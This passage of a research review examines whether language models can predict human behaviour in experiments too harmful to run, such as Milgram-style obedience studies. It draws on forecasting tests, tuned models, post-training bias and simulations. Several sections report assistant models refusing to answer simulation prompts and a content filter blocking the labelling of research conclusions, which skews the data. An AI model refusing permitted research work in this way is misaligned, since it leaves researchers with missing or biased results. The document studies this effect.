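For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people choose, one standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so Astra's mean error corresponds to about 5 points. Most of the effects were small too. The typical effect was 0.20 standard deviations, calculated as the square root of the average squared effect. That average is also the squared error of always predicting zero. Astra reduced this error by nearly half.

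Because the effects in Vivalt's sample are typically small, the test also gives little evidence about whether a model would predict a very large effect, such as the one in the obedience question. The difference between 50% and 5% obedience is 45 points, or 0.9 standard deviations on the same scale, which is more than four times the typical effect in the sample. A few papers that the models forecast badly also account for much of the average squared error.

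The forecasts were less exaggerated than GPT-4's simulations. Vivalt fitted lines relating forecasts to results, and the slopes for Astra and two recent Anthropic models were between 0.86 and 0.90, where 1 means that forecasts were on average neither too extreme nor too cautious. A correction borrowed from elsewhere therefore depends on which test it comes from. Halving a predicted effect of 0.40, as the *Nature* study would suggest, gives 0.20, while multiplying it by Astra's slope gives 0.34. Nobody can tell which correction suits a target condition, because the two tests differ in their models, methods and experiments.

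Vivalt also asked each model for a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. The range contained the result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time for five of the six models, and 65.3% of the time for the oldest, GPT-5.1. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. If that held in a target condition, researchers could use the width of a model's range to judge when not to rely on its answer. But Vivalt checked the ranges only against studies that somebody had been able to run, and a model that is well calibrated on those studies could still be overconfident about an experiment unlike any of them.

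The sample leaned towards studies that are easy to forecast. Vivalt generated 14,103 questions from the plans of 39 papers, and 1,459 questions from 36 papers passed the matching and quality checks. She focused on detailed plans and found that longer plans tended to go with more accurate forecasts. Researchers could partly solve the problem of missing detail by writing equally detailed plans for experiments that no ethics board would approve. The more serious limitation is that the sample could not include any such experiments.

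Vivalt argues that where a trial cannot be done, a good forecast may still be better than the poorly informed beliefs people would otherwise act on. The comparison is fair, because decision-makers still make decisions when evidence is missing. Her results support her argument best for ordinary policies where a trial is possible but nobody has paid for one.

### Whether accuracy falls on sensitive topics

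The clearest evidence that accuracy falls on sensitive topics is the drop from 77% to 42% in the comparison with 156 published studies mentioned above, by Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 on psychology and management experiments in which participants read a scenario and answered questions.

The fall may have more than one cause. A model may avoid answers that sound prejudiced even though some people would give them. The original findings may also be less reliable on these topics, in which case some mismatches come from errors in the human studies. Cui and colleagues compared each simulation with one published result, so if that result arose by chance, a simulation that did not reproduce it would still be a mismatch.

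The models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Many questions about target conditions concern interactions. For example, a researcher may know that people obey less when they can see the victim, and want to know whether this effect grows as the injuries become more severe. A model can predict both main effects correctly and still get this interaction wrong.

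The evidence from field experiments is less clear. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, took 276 experiments from leading economics journals and used Claude to extract 1,261 conclusions from them. For each conclusion, Claude also wrote a version with the direction reversed and a version stating that there was no relationship. OpenAI's models then chose among the three versions based on the experiment's design. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when told to first work out what would decide the answer, and 75% when it answered directly.

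Random guessing would score 33%. But economists publish fewer conclusions of the form "there is no relationship", and a model that has learned to avoid that option would have a 50% chance of being right by guessing between the other two. The test also covered only the direction of a relationship, and Chen and colleagues removed any numbers from the conclusions.

They repeated each question 20 times. The framework was almost always right on 71% of conclusions and almost always wrong on 18%, so about one in five of the conclusions with consistent results were wrong (18 out of 89). Getting the same answer repeatedly is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right, which matters when there is no human result to check it against.

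GPT-4o did better on papers published in 2024, after its training cut-off of October 2023, than on papers from any other year. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that memorisation does not explain the results. But economists commonly circulate working papers long before journal publication, so GPT-4o's training data could have included the findings of a 2024 article from a 2022 working paper. For this reason, Vivalt dated each result by its first public appearance.

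The paper's abstract describes ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas as significant challenges for prediction, but in the regression behind that claim, the share of a conclusion devoted to any of these topics had no significant effect on accuracy. Only combinations of topic and tone had significant effects, and these varied between models and prompts. With GPT-4o and the direct prompt, accuracy was higher for positive conclusions about ethnicity. For ethical dilemmas the coefficient had the opposite sign, which on the same coding means accuracy was higher for negative conclusions, although Chen and colleagues interpret it the other way round. With the prompt that scored 78%, the regression as a whole explained almost none of the variation and was not statistically significant.

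The regression also left out 306 of the 1,261 conclusions, because Claude's content filter stopped it from labelling them. The filter probably removed a disproportionate number of conclusions about violence, abuse or prejudice, which are the most useful for judging whether accuracy falls near forbidden topics.

Bickley reports that GPT-4 performed broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, with some gaps in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. The researchers also tested whether it could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a Covid vaccine. Bickley concludes that a model that refuses to write such posts could still help someone find the most effective ones in an existing set.

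These results make it likely that some models and methods predict less accurately on sensitive topics, but they do not establish how large the decline is. Sensitivity is also an imperfect measure of how close a study is to those that cannot be run. A survey about racial attitudes is sensitive but easy to approve, while an experiment that keeps people awake for a week may involve no sensitive topic and still be too dangerous. Researchers could ask members of ethics boards to rate the risk of each study in a large archive and check whether prediction errors rise with the rating, which none of the four studies did.

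### Withholding a whole kind of task

When researchers test a finished model on new studies, they have to guess how similar those studies are to what the model has read. When they tune a model on human data themselves, they can control at least part of that similarity. Marcel Binz and colleagues did so in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made their model, Centaur, by tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychology experiments with more than 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices.

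Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on three tasks that differed increasingly from its training data. The first changed only the cover story, replacing the spaceships in a training task with magic carpets. The second changed the task's structure by having people choose repeatedly among three options with uncertain rewards, whereas similar experiments in Psych-101 offered two. The third used logical reasoning problems, a kind of task they had kept out of Psych-101. Centaur predicted people's choices better than untuned Llama in all three.

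These results are good evidence that tuning taught Centaur something more general than the individual tasks. They are weaker evidence about a forbidden experiment than the phrase "entirely new domain" suggests. A logic problem has a correct answer that many people reach, so a model that can solve the problem already predicts much of their behaviour. All the tasks were harmless enough for a laboratory or an online study. In the tasks with repeated choices, Centaur could also use the participant's own earlier choices, which do not exist for a target condition. Later experiments that reworded Centaur's tasks also raised doubts about how much it relies on the instructions.

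*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) moves from laboratory tasks to the kind of study that most simulations imitate. Its data set, SocSci210, holds 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. In the conference version, Kolluri and colleagues report that their best tuned model matched the distribution of human answers in completely unseen studies 36% better than the model they started from. The gain was larger when they trained on some conditions of a study and predicted the others.

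That difference is informative because a new condition in a familiar study is closer to the training data than a new study is. Researchers with results from milder versions of an obedience experiment would have the advantage of predicting a new condition in a familiar study, provided the forbidden version differs from the milder ones no more than the withheld conditions differed from the rest. The remaining error matters as well as the relative gain. Cutting an average error of 25 points by 36% leaves 16 points, which may still be too much for the purpose.

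Tuning can correct the exaggerated effects that simulated participants tend to produce. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a tuned model whose training included 63 social science experiments. Individual answers from such experiments are rarely public, so the researchers invented respondents whose answers matched the published averages, standard deviations and effects. They withheld another 15 experiments for testing. Chiron predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 90.5% of 42 comparisons. On 25 effects from eight of the studies, its average error was 0.224 standard deviations, compared with 1.254 to 3.895 for leading general-purpose models.

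The general-purpose models' errors were more than ten times larger than Vivalt's. Some of the gap must come from the experiments, but the method of asking matters too. Standardised effects are too large when simulated answers vary too little. For example, if the answers have a tenth of the human standard deviation, a real effect of 0.2 becomes 2.0. Vivalt asked for effects in their original units where possible, and divided them by standard deviations from human data. For a target condition, a researcher would do better to ask for a difference in percentage points than to calculate a standardised effect from simulated answers.

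Chiron's average error is still about the size of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect. Leakage is also a problem for all three tuned models. Researchers can withhold a published experiment from tuning, but it may already be in the text on which the underlying model was first trained, and they cannot remove it from there. Comparing the tuned model with the original, as Binz and Kolluri and their colleagues did, shows what tuning added, but not how well either would predict an experiment that did not appear in any form in their training data.

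### Copies of particular people

A digital twin is a simulated participant built to answer as one particular person would. Digital twins are a harder test than simulated samples because errors about individuals can cancel out in an average. For example, if 50 out of 100 people would obey and a model predicts that only the other 50 would, it gets the share exactly right but is wrong about every person.

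Predicting individuals remained difficult in 2026. In September, *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026), a Science News article, reported on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. Ye and colleagues gave Chiron some of a person's answers or writing and had it predict answers withheld from it. Across 29 kinds of data, mostly questionnaires, it was right 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for general-purpose models.

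Four of the 29 were questionnaires that the researchers had left out of Chiron's prediction training, including a personality inventory and a test of manipulativeness. They resemble the questionnaires that remained. Three of the four also appear in the data used in another part of the project to train Chiron to estimate psychological traits, so the model may have seen them there. Success on these four is evidence of how well Chiron predicts answers to new questions of a familiar type, but it provides little evidence of how well Chiron would predict what a person would do if ordered to cause injury.

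Chiron's trait estimates correlated with people's own reports at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.32 to 0.35 for general-purpose models. Chiron's estimates therefore account for about 15% of the variation in those reports (0.39 squared). If obedience under extreme pressure depends on traits that a questionnaire barely measures, a thousand detailed digital twins may predict it no better than a thousand short descriptions.

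A twin may still be useful when researchers can check averages. Vivalt mentions work by Raj Chetty and colleagues (2026), who use digital twins to predict how people in workforce training would have fared without it. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the training, but in a randomised experiment researchers can compare the twins' average predicted outcome with the control group's average. They cannot make this comparison for a target condition, where the outcome is missing for everyone.

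### A random sample of new games

The tests described so far use whatever studies researchers happened to have run. For the random sampling mentioned earlier, Benjamin Manning and John Horton combined different rules to create a population of 883,320 games, nearly all of them new (*General Social Agents*, 2025).

The researchers built their simulated players from a few related games for which human data existed, including one in which players choose a number from 11 to 20. They gave the players written instructions based on theories of how people reason about an opponent, and chose the mix of players that best fitted the human data. They then drew 1,500 games from the population of games, had people play them and compared the results with predictions they had already registered. On average, the simulated players predicted people's first moves better than an unmodified model did, and better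 than game theory's equilibria, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone.

The researchers sampled the 1,500 games at random, so they can estimate, to within about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the share of the whole population of games in which their players beat the equilibrium. Almost all of the games were new, so the model could not have read how people play them.

The method also makes researchers state what they are generalising to, by listing a set of rules and all their combinations instead of referring vaguely to "economic games". A researcher interested in obedience could define a population of scenarios by combining the source of the order, the distance to the victim, the severity of the injury and the penalty for refusing. An ethics board would approve some of the combinations, and testing the model on a random sample of those would show which features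 increase its errors. Claims about the forbidden combinations would need a further argument about how the errors change.

### Measuring error against distance

Researchers could make that argument more precise by withholding tasks at increasing distances from the training tasks and plotting the model's error against distance. Centaur's three tests already have this form, but three points are too few to draw a curve, and the tasks differ in difficulty as well as distance. A model may do worse on logic problems than on gambling simply because people's answers to logic problems are harder to predict.

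Researchers can separate the effect of a task's difficulty from the effect of its distance from the training data by keeping the test task fixed and changing the training data. They tune one copy of the model on every task except the test task, a second copy on the same tasks minus those most similar to the test task, and so on. Each copy then predicts the same human results, so any increase in error comes from the training data. Every copy should train on the same number of choices, because otherwise the later copies would also have less data to learn from. Repeating this for many test tasks gives an average error at each distance.

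Researchers have to decide how to measure the distance between tasks before they see the errors. Otherwise, they could pick a measure that makes the curve look smooth. They could count the features on which two tasks differ, have experts judge similarity, or have a program compare the task descriptions. They should also subtract the error due to the limited number of human participants, as Vivalt did by subtracting the squared standard error of each reported effect.

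Suppose the average errors turn out as follows, and the target condition is at distance 8.

| Distance from training tasks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured error, in points | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 10.1 | – |
| Straight line | 3.6 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 9.7 | 14 |
| Doubling every three steps | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 10.1 | 20 |

The straight line stays within 0.4 points of the measured errors, a difference too small for most studies of this kind to detect. Yet the two curves differ by 6 points at the target. A researcher who reports an expected error of "14 to 20 points" assumes that the error beyond the last measurement follows one of these curves or something between them.

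The estimate also treats distance from the training tasks as a single quantity. A task about filling in tax forms and a task about punishing a stranger may be equally far from the training tasks, but only the second is closer than they are to an experiment on harmful orders. If none of the withheld tasks is closer to that experiment, the curve measures how errors grow as the subject matter becomes less familiar, but not how they grow with the severity of the harm.

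Researchers can deal with this by measuring distance along the dimension that makes the target condition forbidden. In the obedience example, an ethics board allows severity levels 1 to 5, and the target is level 9. Researchers could tune a model on level 1 alone and test it on levels 2 to 5, then tune it on levels 1 and 2 and test it on levels 3 to 5, and so on. The longest test, from level 1 to level 5, covers four steps, which is also the gap between level 5 and level 9. Researchers therefore don't have to extend the curve beyond the distances they tested.

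The design still assumes that four steps at the top of the scale are like four steps at the bottom, which is false if people behave as in the threshold model. A model that learns the steady fall of 5 points per level would then pass all of these tests without error and still be 45 points too high at level 9. However, the design would catch a model that fails to extrapolate even where people's behaviour changes smoothly, which a test on randomly chosen levels would often miss.

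Economists have worked out what such tests can guarantee under stated assumptions. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Isaiah Andrews and colleagues (2022) studied predictions of how much people value lotteries, such as the sure payment someone considers as good as a 50% chance of $100. They fitted models to data from some groups of participants and lotteries and tested them on others. Flexible machine-learning programs predicted better than standard economic models when the training and test data came from the same source, but worse when the sources differed.

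Those machine-learning programs were trained only on the lottery data, while a language model has also been trained on a vast amount of other text, so the result may not apply to language models. Still, it shows that the best model under familiar conditions can be the worse choice under unfamiliar ones. A plot of error against distance should therefore include a simple baseline, such as an economic theory or the average result of the training tasks. If the language model's error rises above the baseline's before the plot reaches the target's distance, the model's lead on ordinary tests is no reason to prefer it for the target.

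Andrews and colleagues also derive ranges that contain a model's error in a new setting with a chosen probability, assuming that the new setting and the tested ones are independent draws from the same source. The simplest version uses only the ranking of the errors. Suppose researchers plan to measure a fixed model's error in 19 settings drawn at random and then in a twentieth. Each of the 20 settings is equally likely to have the largest error, so before measuring any of them, the researchers can be 95% confident that the twentieth error will be no larger than the largest of the first 19. If that largest error turns out to be 12 points, the range for the twentieth error extends up to 12 points.

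The guarantee weakens if the new setting comes from a different source. If no type of setting is more than five times as common in the new source as in the old one, the 5% chance can rise to at most 25%. Forbidden conditions never appear among the tested settings, so no multiple is large enough and the calculation gives no limit. A researcher who still wants to use the range has to argue that the reason a condition is forbidden doesn't affect how well the model predicts it. That may be plausible if the condition is forbidden because it requires deception about something minor, but it is much less plausible if people would be reacting to the same danger or cruelty that makes the experiment unacceptable.

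## How assistant training changes predictions of harmful and irrational conduct

People who face danger or an order to hurt someone may panic, lie, misjudge the risk or do as they are told. Developers train assistant models to be correct, polite and harmless, so this training could distort predictions most in the conditions that researchers cannot study. Most simulations still use assistant models because they are easier to obtain and prompt than base models.

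### How post-training shifts the answers

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common kind of post-training, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to score answers as those people would, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give a formula for the ideal outcome:

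new probability ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

The number β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour, and the sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 100%. Suppose raters prefer answers in which a person refuses to hurt someone, so that "refuses" scores 3β higher than "obeys". Training then multiplies the odds of "refuses" against "obeys" by e³, or about 20.

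| Base model: share who obey | Assistant model: share who obey | Expected number obeying, out of 1,000 simulated participants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% | 47 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 12 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 3 |
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5 |

If the base model's answer is 50%, the assistant model's answer is about 5%, and the obedience question is which rate is closer to the truth. A researcher would need to know the scores used in training to calculate the base model's answer from the assistant model's. Developers choose those scores to improve how a model treats its users, so it is unclear how much the shift applies to predictions about other people.

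### The effect on ordinary decisions

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of base and post-trained models. The researchers assembled Psych-201, a set of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. They gave each model a participant's session up to a given response and recorded the probability the model assigned to the participant's actual response.

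The score for a response is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. A response scores 0.69 if the model gave it a 50% probability and 2.30 if the model gave it 10%. The best model's average was 1.557, which corresponds to a probability of about 21% for a typical human response. Unlike the percentage of correct predictions, this score can show differences between models on rare conduct. If 5% of people obey an order, a model that gives obedience a 5% probability scores 0.20 on average, and one that gives it 0.3% scores 0.29.

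Base models beat their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues report an average gap, measured by the standardised effect size Cohen's d, of 0.11 for training to follow instructions, 0.14 for training to reason step by step and 0.07 for training to handle images. The gap for instruction training grew over successive generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

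Excessive certainty about the most common answer cannot fully explain why post-trained models scored worse. If post-training had only made models too sure of that answer, they would still rank it first, and their accuracy would not fall. Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models were also less accurate on tasks with a fixed set of options.

The gaps are small. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.14 means that a randomly chosen score from the reasoning model is worse than one from the base model 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. But 0.14 is an average, and it would be the same if training made no difference in nine experiments out of ten and a very large difference, 1.4, in the tenth. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, gives averages of 0.06 for economic games,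 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for tasks about language.

Psych-201 contains very little harmful conduct. Most of the studies added since Centaur was built concern gambling, learning from rewards, or words. In the studies closest to harm, people judge what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash, or can betray a partner for points. The collection is good evidence that post-training affects predictions of everyday choices, but it cannot show whether the effect is larger when people are cruel or terrified.

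Describing the participant did not help. When Binz and colleagues added facts such as age, gender, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis to the prompt, the scores changed by between −0.02 and 0.02. The description may have been redundant because the model already had the person's earlier choices from the same session. A description might matter more in a target condition, where there are no earlier choices, but this test provides no evidence of this.

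### Games in which people retaliate

Shapira and colleagues compared how well base and assistant models predict conduct that people would not always defend. They used 120 pairs of models, each pair from the same developer, and 10,050 decisions by people who bargained over money, negotiated a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. For each model, they measured the correlation between its predicted probabilities of accepting or cooperating and people's actual decisions. The base model's correlation was higher in 213 of 235 valid comparisons.

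The result reversed when people had no history with an opponent. Assistant models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 in the first round and lost 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training made the models better at predicting choices that follow textbook advice and worse at predicting what people do after someone has cheated or favoured them.

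Changing the instructions did not close the gap. Base models still did better than assistant models in 105 of 108 comparisons when the prompt asked for a prediction of what a human would do, and in 100 of 106 when it described a selfish player. This is a problem for researchers who hope to avoid the bias by asking an assistant model to forecast a person's behaviour instead of playing the part of that person. However, the assistant models in Vivalt's study forecast average treatment effects fairly well, so the problem may be worse for individual choices in a long interaction than for averages.

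An obedience experiment with escalating orders is a long interaction of this kind. Each participant decides whether to continue after having already obeyed several times, and a step-by-step simulation has to predict how that earlier obedience affects the decision. The games suggest that the choice of model matters more in such a simulation than in a single question about the final order, although bargaining over a price is very different from hurting someone.

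Shapira and colleagues call the assistant models' bias "normative", a word that covers both what raters approve of and what is rational in game theory. The two can conflict, since betrayal is the rational choice in a prisoner's dilemma played once. In the one-shot games, the assistant models' predictions were closer than the base models' to those of game theory. This is clearer evidence of a bias towards textbook answers than of a bias towards kindness.

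The small gap for economic games in Psych-201 is compatible with these results. The studies added to Psych-201 include one-shot games, where post-training helped in Shapira and colleagues' tests. They also include repeated games from the same source as theirs, where the base models' typical lead in correlation was only 0.04 to 0.11. They do not include the bargaining game, where the lead reached 0.36 among the largest models.

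### Answers that are too accurate

A simulated participant's answers may also draw on facts that people do not know. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* includes an early test in which 1,500 simulated participants answered general-knowledge questions. The table compares simulated answers to two of the questions with those of 52 people in an earlier study. Davinci is a base model from OpenAI, and GPT-4 is an assistant model. The spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

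| Answers from | Melting point of aluminium, °C (correct: 660) | Spread | Bones in an adult (correct: 206) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 240 | 532 | 190 | 108 |
| Davinci | 435 | 887 | 136 | 346 |
| GPT-4 | 660 | 0 | 206 | 0 |

At least half of the participants simulated by GPT-4 gave exactly the right answer to both questions. Those simulated by Davinci were ignorant, as people are, but their typical errors differed in size from people's and their guesses varied too much. Aher and colleagues suspected that post-training made the simulated answers more accurate, because accuracy was higher in OpenAI's more heavily trained models. They could not confirm this because OpenAI had not released details of how the models differed.

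This kind of error would matter when simulating an emergency. If most people in a burning building overestimate how long they have to get out, a simulated crowd that acts on the correct time will leave earlier than real people would. Post-training does not always make answers more rational, though. Shapira and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues in which instruction training introduced cognitive biases that the base models did not have.

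### Answers that are too alike

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies. Fourteen compared the simulation with human data. Nine of those checked how much the answers varied, and seven of the nine found less variation than in people. In one study, players tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the human peaks at 33, 50 and 66 but gave far fewer of the numbers in between.

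If simulated participants vary too little, a rare response can disappear even when their average is correct. Suppose the point at which people stop obeying on the nine-level severity scale follows a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Level 9 is then two standard deviations above the average, and about 2.3% of people would obey past it. If simulated participants have the same average but a standard deviation of 1, level 9 is four standard deviations above the average, and only about 0.003% would obey past it. A researcher would expect 23 such people in a real sample of 1,000, but would have to simulate more than 30,000 participants to expect one.

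Wu and colleagues trace the uniformity to the original training on text, which they argue rewards common expressions and suppresses marginal ones. But a model scores best at predicting text when it gives every continuation its true frequency, including rare ones. The formula for post-training gives a more direct reason for rare answers to disappear. A base model can still underestimate how common conduct is when people seldom write about it, or overestimate it when they write about the conduct because it is shocking.

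### Playing immoral people

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well assistant models play immoral characters. Their benchmark, Moral RolePlay, has 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A model receives a character's profile and a scene and continues the story. Another language model scores the continuation, starting from 5 and deducting points for speech, thoughts and actions that do not fit the character.

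The average score was 3.21 for heroes, 3.14 for good people with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was from good people with flaws to egoists. This drop matters for obedience studies because a participant who hurts a stranger to avoid an awkward scene is closer to an egoist than to a villain.

Models had more trouble portraying scheming than violence. Among villains' traits, hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness had the largest score deductions. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a scene between two calculating rulers as a shouting match with insults and shoving. Models did well with Francis Begbie, the impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*. A simulation could therefore contain about the right amount of aggression and still miss people who hide the harm they cause.

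Yi and colleagues attribute models' weaker portrayals of villains to safety training, but they did not test any base models, so they cannot rule out that villains are simply harder to write. They also argue that the models with the most safety training did worst, citing the Claude models' places between 10th and 16th out of 18, but DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max took the two lowest places. The benchmark uses a language model to judge how closely responses match fictional characters, and novelists' villains may not behave like real offenders.

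Comparisons with real people suggest something similar. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people (867 people in total) about a doctor who either reported fraudulent billing or kept quiet. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across versions of the story in the same order as people did, but described the whistleblower as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. A model that underrates self-interest could match people's moral judgements and still mispredict how they act when incentives change. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a comparison with published human data.

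Assistant-trained models can portray people as worse than they are, as well as nicer. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review, describes safety-trained agents that avoid conflict and settle into polite agreement. But in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), a study of simulated social media users, models wrote few toxic replies when the prompt contained no history of the user, and more when it did. In one comparison, nearly all the models were more toxic than the people they were imitating. Wu and colleagues report similarly mixed results in studies of cooperation, where some models forgave betrayal more than people do and others never cooperated again after a single betrayal. A researcher therefore cannot correct for assistant training by raising every prediction of bad behaviour by a fixed amount.

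### When the model declines to answer

An assistant model may also decline to take part in a simulation. A reply such as "I can't help with that" is missing data, not a prediction that the participant would disobey. Missing answers distort a comparison if the model declines more often in one condition than in another, or more often when its answer would have been unpleasant.

Suppose researchers use a model to simulate 1,000 participants who can see the victim's injuries. If the model answered every time, 400 participants would obey and 600 would not. But it declines to answer in 200 of the 400 cases that would have ended in obedience, so the obedience rate among the remaining 800 answers is 25% instead of 40%. If the rate is 60% when participants cannot see the injuries, and the model never declines in that condition, the apparent effect of seeing them grows from 20 percentage points to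 35.

Researchers can calculate how much refusals could change the result by counting the missing answers both ways. If all 200 missing participants would have disobeyed, the obedience rate is 20%, and if all would have obeyed, it is 40%. The rate the model would have predicted without refusals lies within this range, but it may still differ from how people would behave.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found selective refusal of this kind in simulations of minimal-group experiments, in which people divide rewards between members of arbitrary groups and tend to favour their own group. The measure of favouritism came only from the runs in which the model answered. Giving the model either of two roles sharply reduced refusals, although describing the participant did not make predictions more accurate in Psych-201.

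### Base models and human data as remedies

Using a base model avoids the effects of post-training, but researchers often cannot get one. Shapira and colleagues could test only models with published weights, because developers of closed models do not offer base versions. Base models also depend heavily on the form of the prompt. When the prompt ended in a half-finished data record, the models put about 90% of their probability on valid decisions such as "accept" or "reject". With looser wording, that share fell below 10%, which is too little for reliable predictions.

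A base model predicts how a text will continue, which may not match what people would do. Given the opening of an obedience experiment, it may continue with a textbook summary, a thriller or a news report about a scandal, and cruelty is more common in some of these kinds of text than in others. Base models predicted behaviour in repeated games better than assistant models did, which is a reason to try them on harmful conduct, but none of the comparisons between the two tested them on it.

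The other proposed remedy is tuning on human data. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur's predictions improved by 0.28 on the scale used for Psych-201, with a standard error of 0.10. This gain is larger than the average loss from instruction or reasoning training, so further training can make a model either more or less like people. But *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* found that even Centaur's answers differed from people's when small changes in wording altered the meaning of a question.

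Centaur also learned from harmless tasks. To correct a model's bias in predicting cruelty, developers would probably need records of people being cruel, such as transcripts of older obedience experiments. Few such records exist, and researchers who use them to tune a model can no longer use them to test it.

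## Obedience experiments and their milder, virtual and role-played substitutes

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s are the closest human evidence on the obedience question. Researchers have since simulated them with language models, and have also designed versions that an ethics board will approve. Each approved version leaves out some part of the original situation, and it is weaker evidence about that situation if the missing part was a reason people obeyed.

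### Milgram's result and the forecasts before it

Milgram told his participants that he was studying how punishment affects learning. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher" and an actor the "learner", whom the experimenter strapped into a chair in the next room. Whenever the learner gave a wrong answer, the teacher was told to press the next of 30 switches, which ran from 15 to 450 volts. The teachers did not know that the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a teacher refused to go on, the experimenter worked through four set phrases, ending with "you have no other choice, you must go on".

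In the first published experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 80%.

Milgram had also described the procedure in detail to 14 psychology students and asked how many people out of 100 would go to the end. Their answers ranged from 0 to 3, more than 60 percentage points below the actual rate. This makes the experiment a useful test for a language model, because a model that had learned only common opinion about how people behave would also predict a very low rate.

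### A simulation with 100 named participants

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai simulated the experiment with text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model with some training to follow instructions. They took the ten most common surnames in each of five racial groups and combined each with "Mr." and "Ms.", which gave 100 participants. The prompt contained no other description of the person.

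The prompt began as a record of the actions of a participant, such as Ms. Wagner, in a study of memory and learning. It included many of Milgram's details, such as the payment, the electric chair and a sample shock of 45 volts. A program then added the current voltage, the learner's latest behaviour and, on a new line, the participant's name. The model wrote what the participant did next.

The model also scored its own text. The program kept the first sentence of each continuation and prompted the model with two questions: whether the participant had stopped the experiment, and whether the participant had shocked the victim. An answer counted if the model gave it a probability above 50%. After a refusal, the program added one of the experimenter's set phrases and had the model generate another continuation. A run ended when the participant stopped the experiment, the set phrases ran out or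 the shocks reached 450 volts.

The participant went to the end in 75 of the 100 runs. The difference between 75% and Milgram's 65% has a standard error of about 9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The two studies differ more in where participants stopped.

| Last shock given | People (40) | Simulated participants (100) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 300 volts | 0% | 2% |
| 300 volts | 12.5% | 18% |
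| 315 to 435 volts | 22.5% | 5% |
| 450 volts | 65% | 75% |

Among those who went past 300 volts, 74% of the people (26 of 35) and 94% of the simulated participants (75 of 80) finished. Nearly all the simulated dropouts occurred when the learner started pounding on the wall, while people kept dropping out over the next five shocks. A researcher who used this simulation to study behaviour after the learner falls silent would conclude that almost nobody stops at that stage.

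The scoring of the free text was also loose. Aher and colleagues list the final sentences of the 25 runs that ended early. In six, the participant only called, informed, consulted, looked at or appealed to the experimenter, and in two the experimenter stepped in to prevent the shock. Milgram's experimenter would have told those six participants to go on, and he never stepped in to stop anyone. If all eight had gone on to 450 volts, the simulated rate would have been 83%. After a trial run in which the model kept writing that participants had ended the experiment, Aher and colleagues had added the question about stopping. This was a sensible fix, but the final percentage depends on how the model answered that question.

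### Whether the model remembered the result

Aher and colleagues accept that their models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of the classic experiments, so they wrote a new obedience scenario. In it, a company pays two people to take part in a study of sleepiness and driving. One is strapped into a driving simulator after an injection that mimics sleep deprivation. The other reads aloud to keep the driver awake and, whenever the driving becomes dangerous, must press a button that submerges the driver in water. After the 20th submersion the driver pulls over and starts honking the horn, and after the 22nd there is silence.

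Again, 75 of the 100 simulated participants continued to the end. No human has taken part in this experiment, so the result is an unchecked prediction for a target condition. Aher and colleagues warn against comparing it directly with human data.

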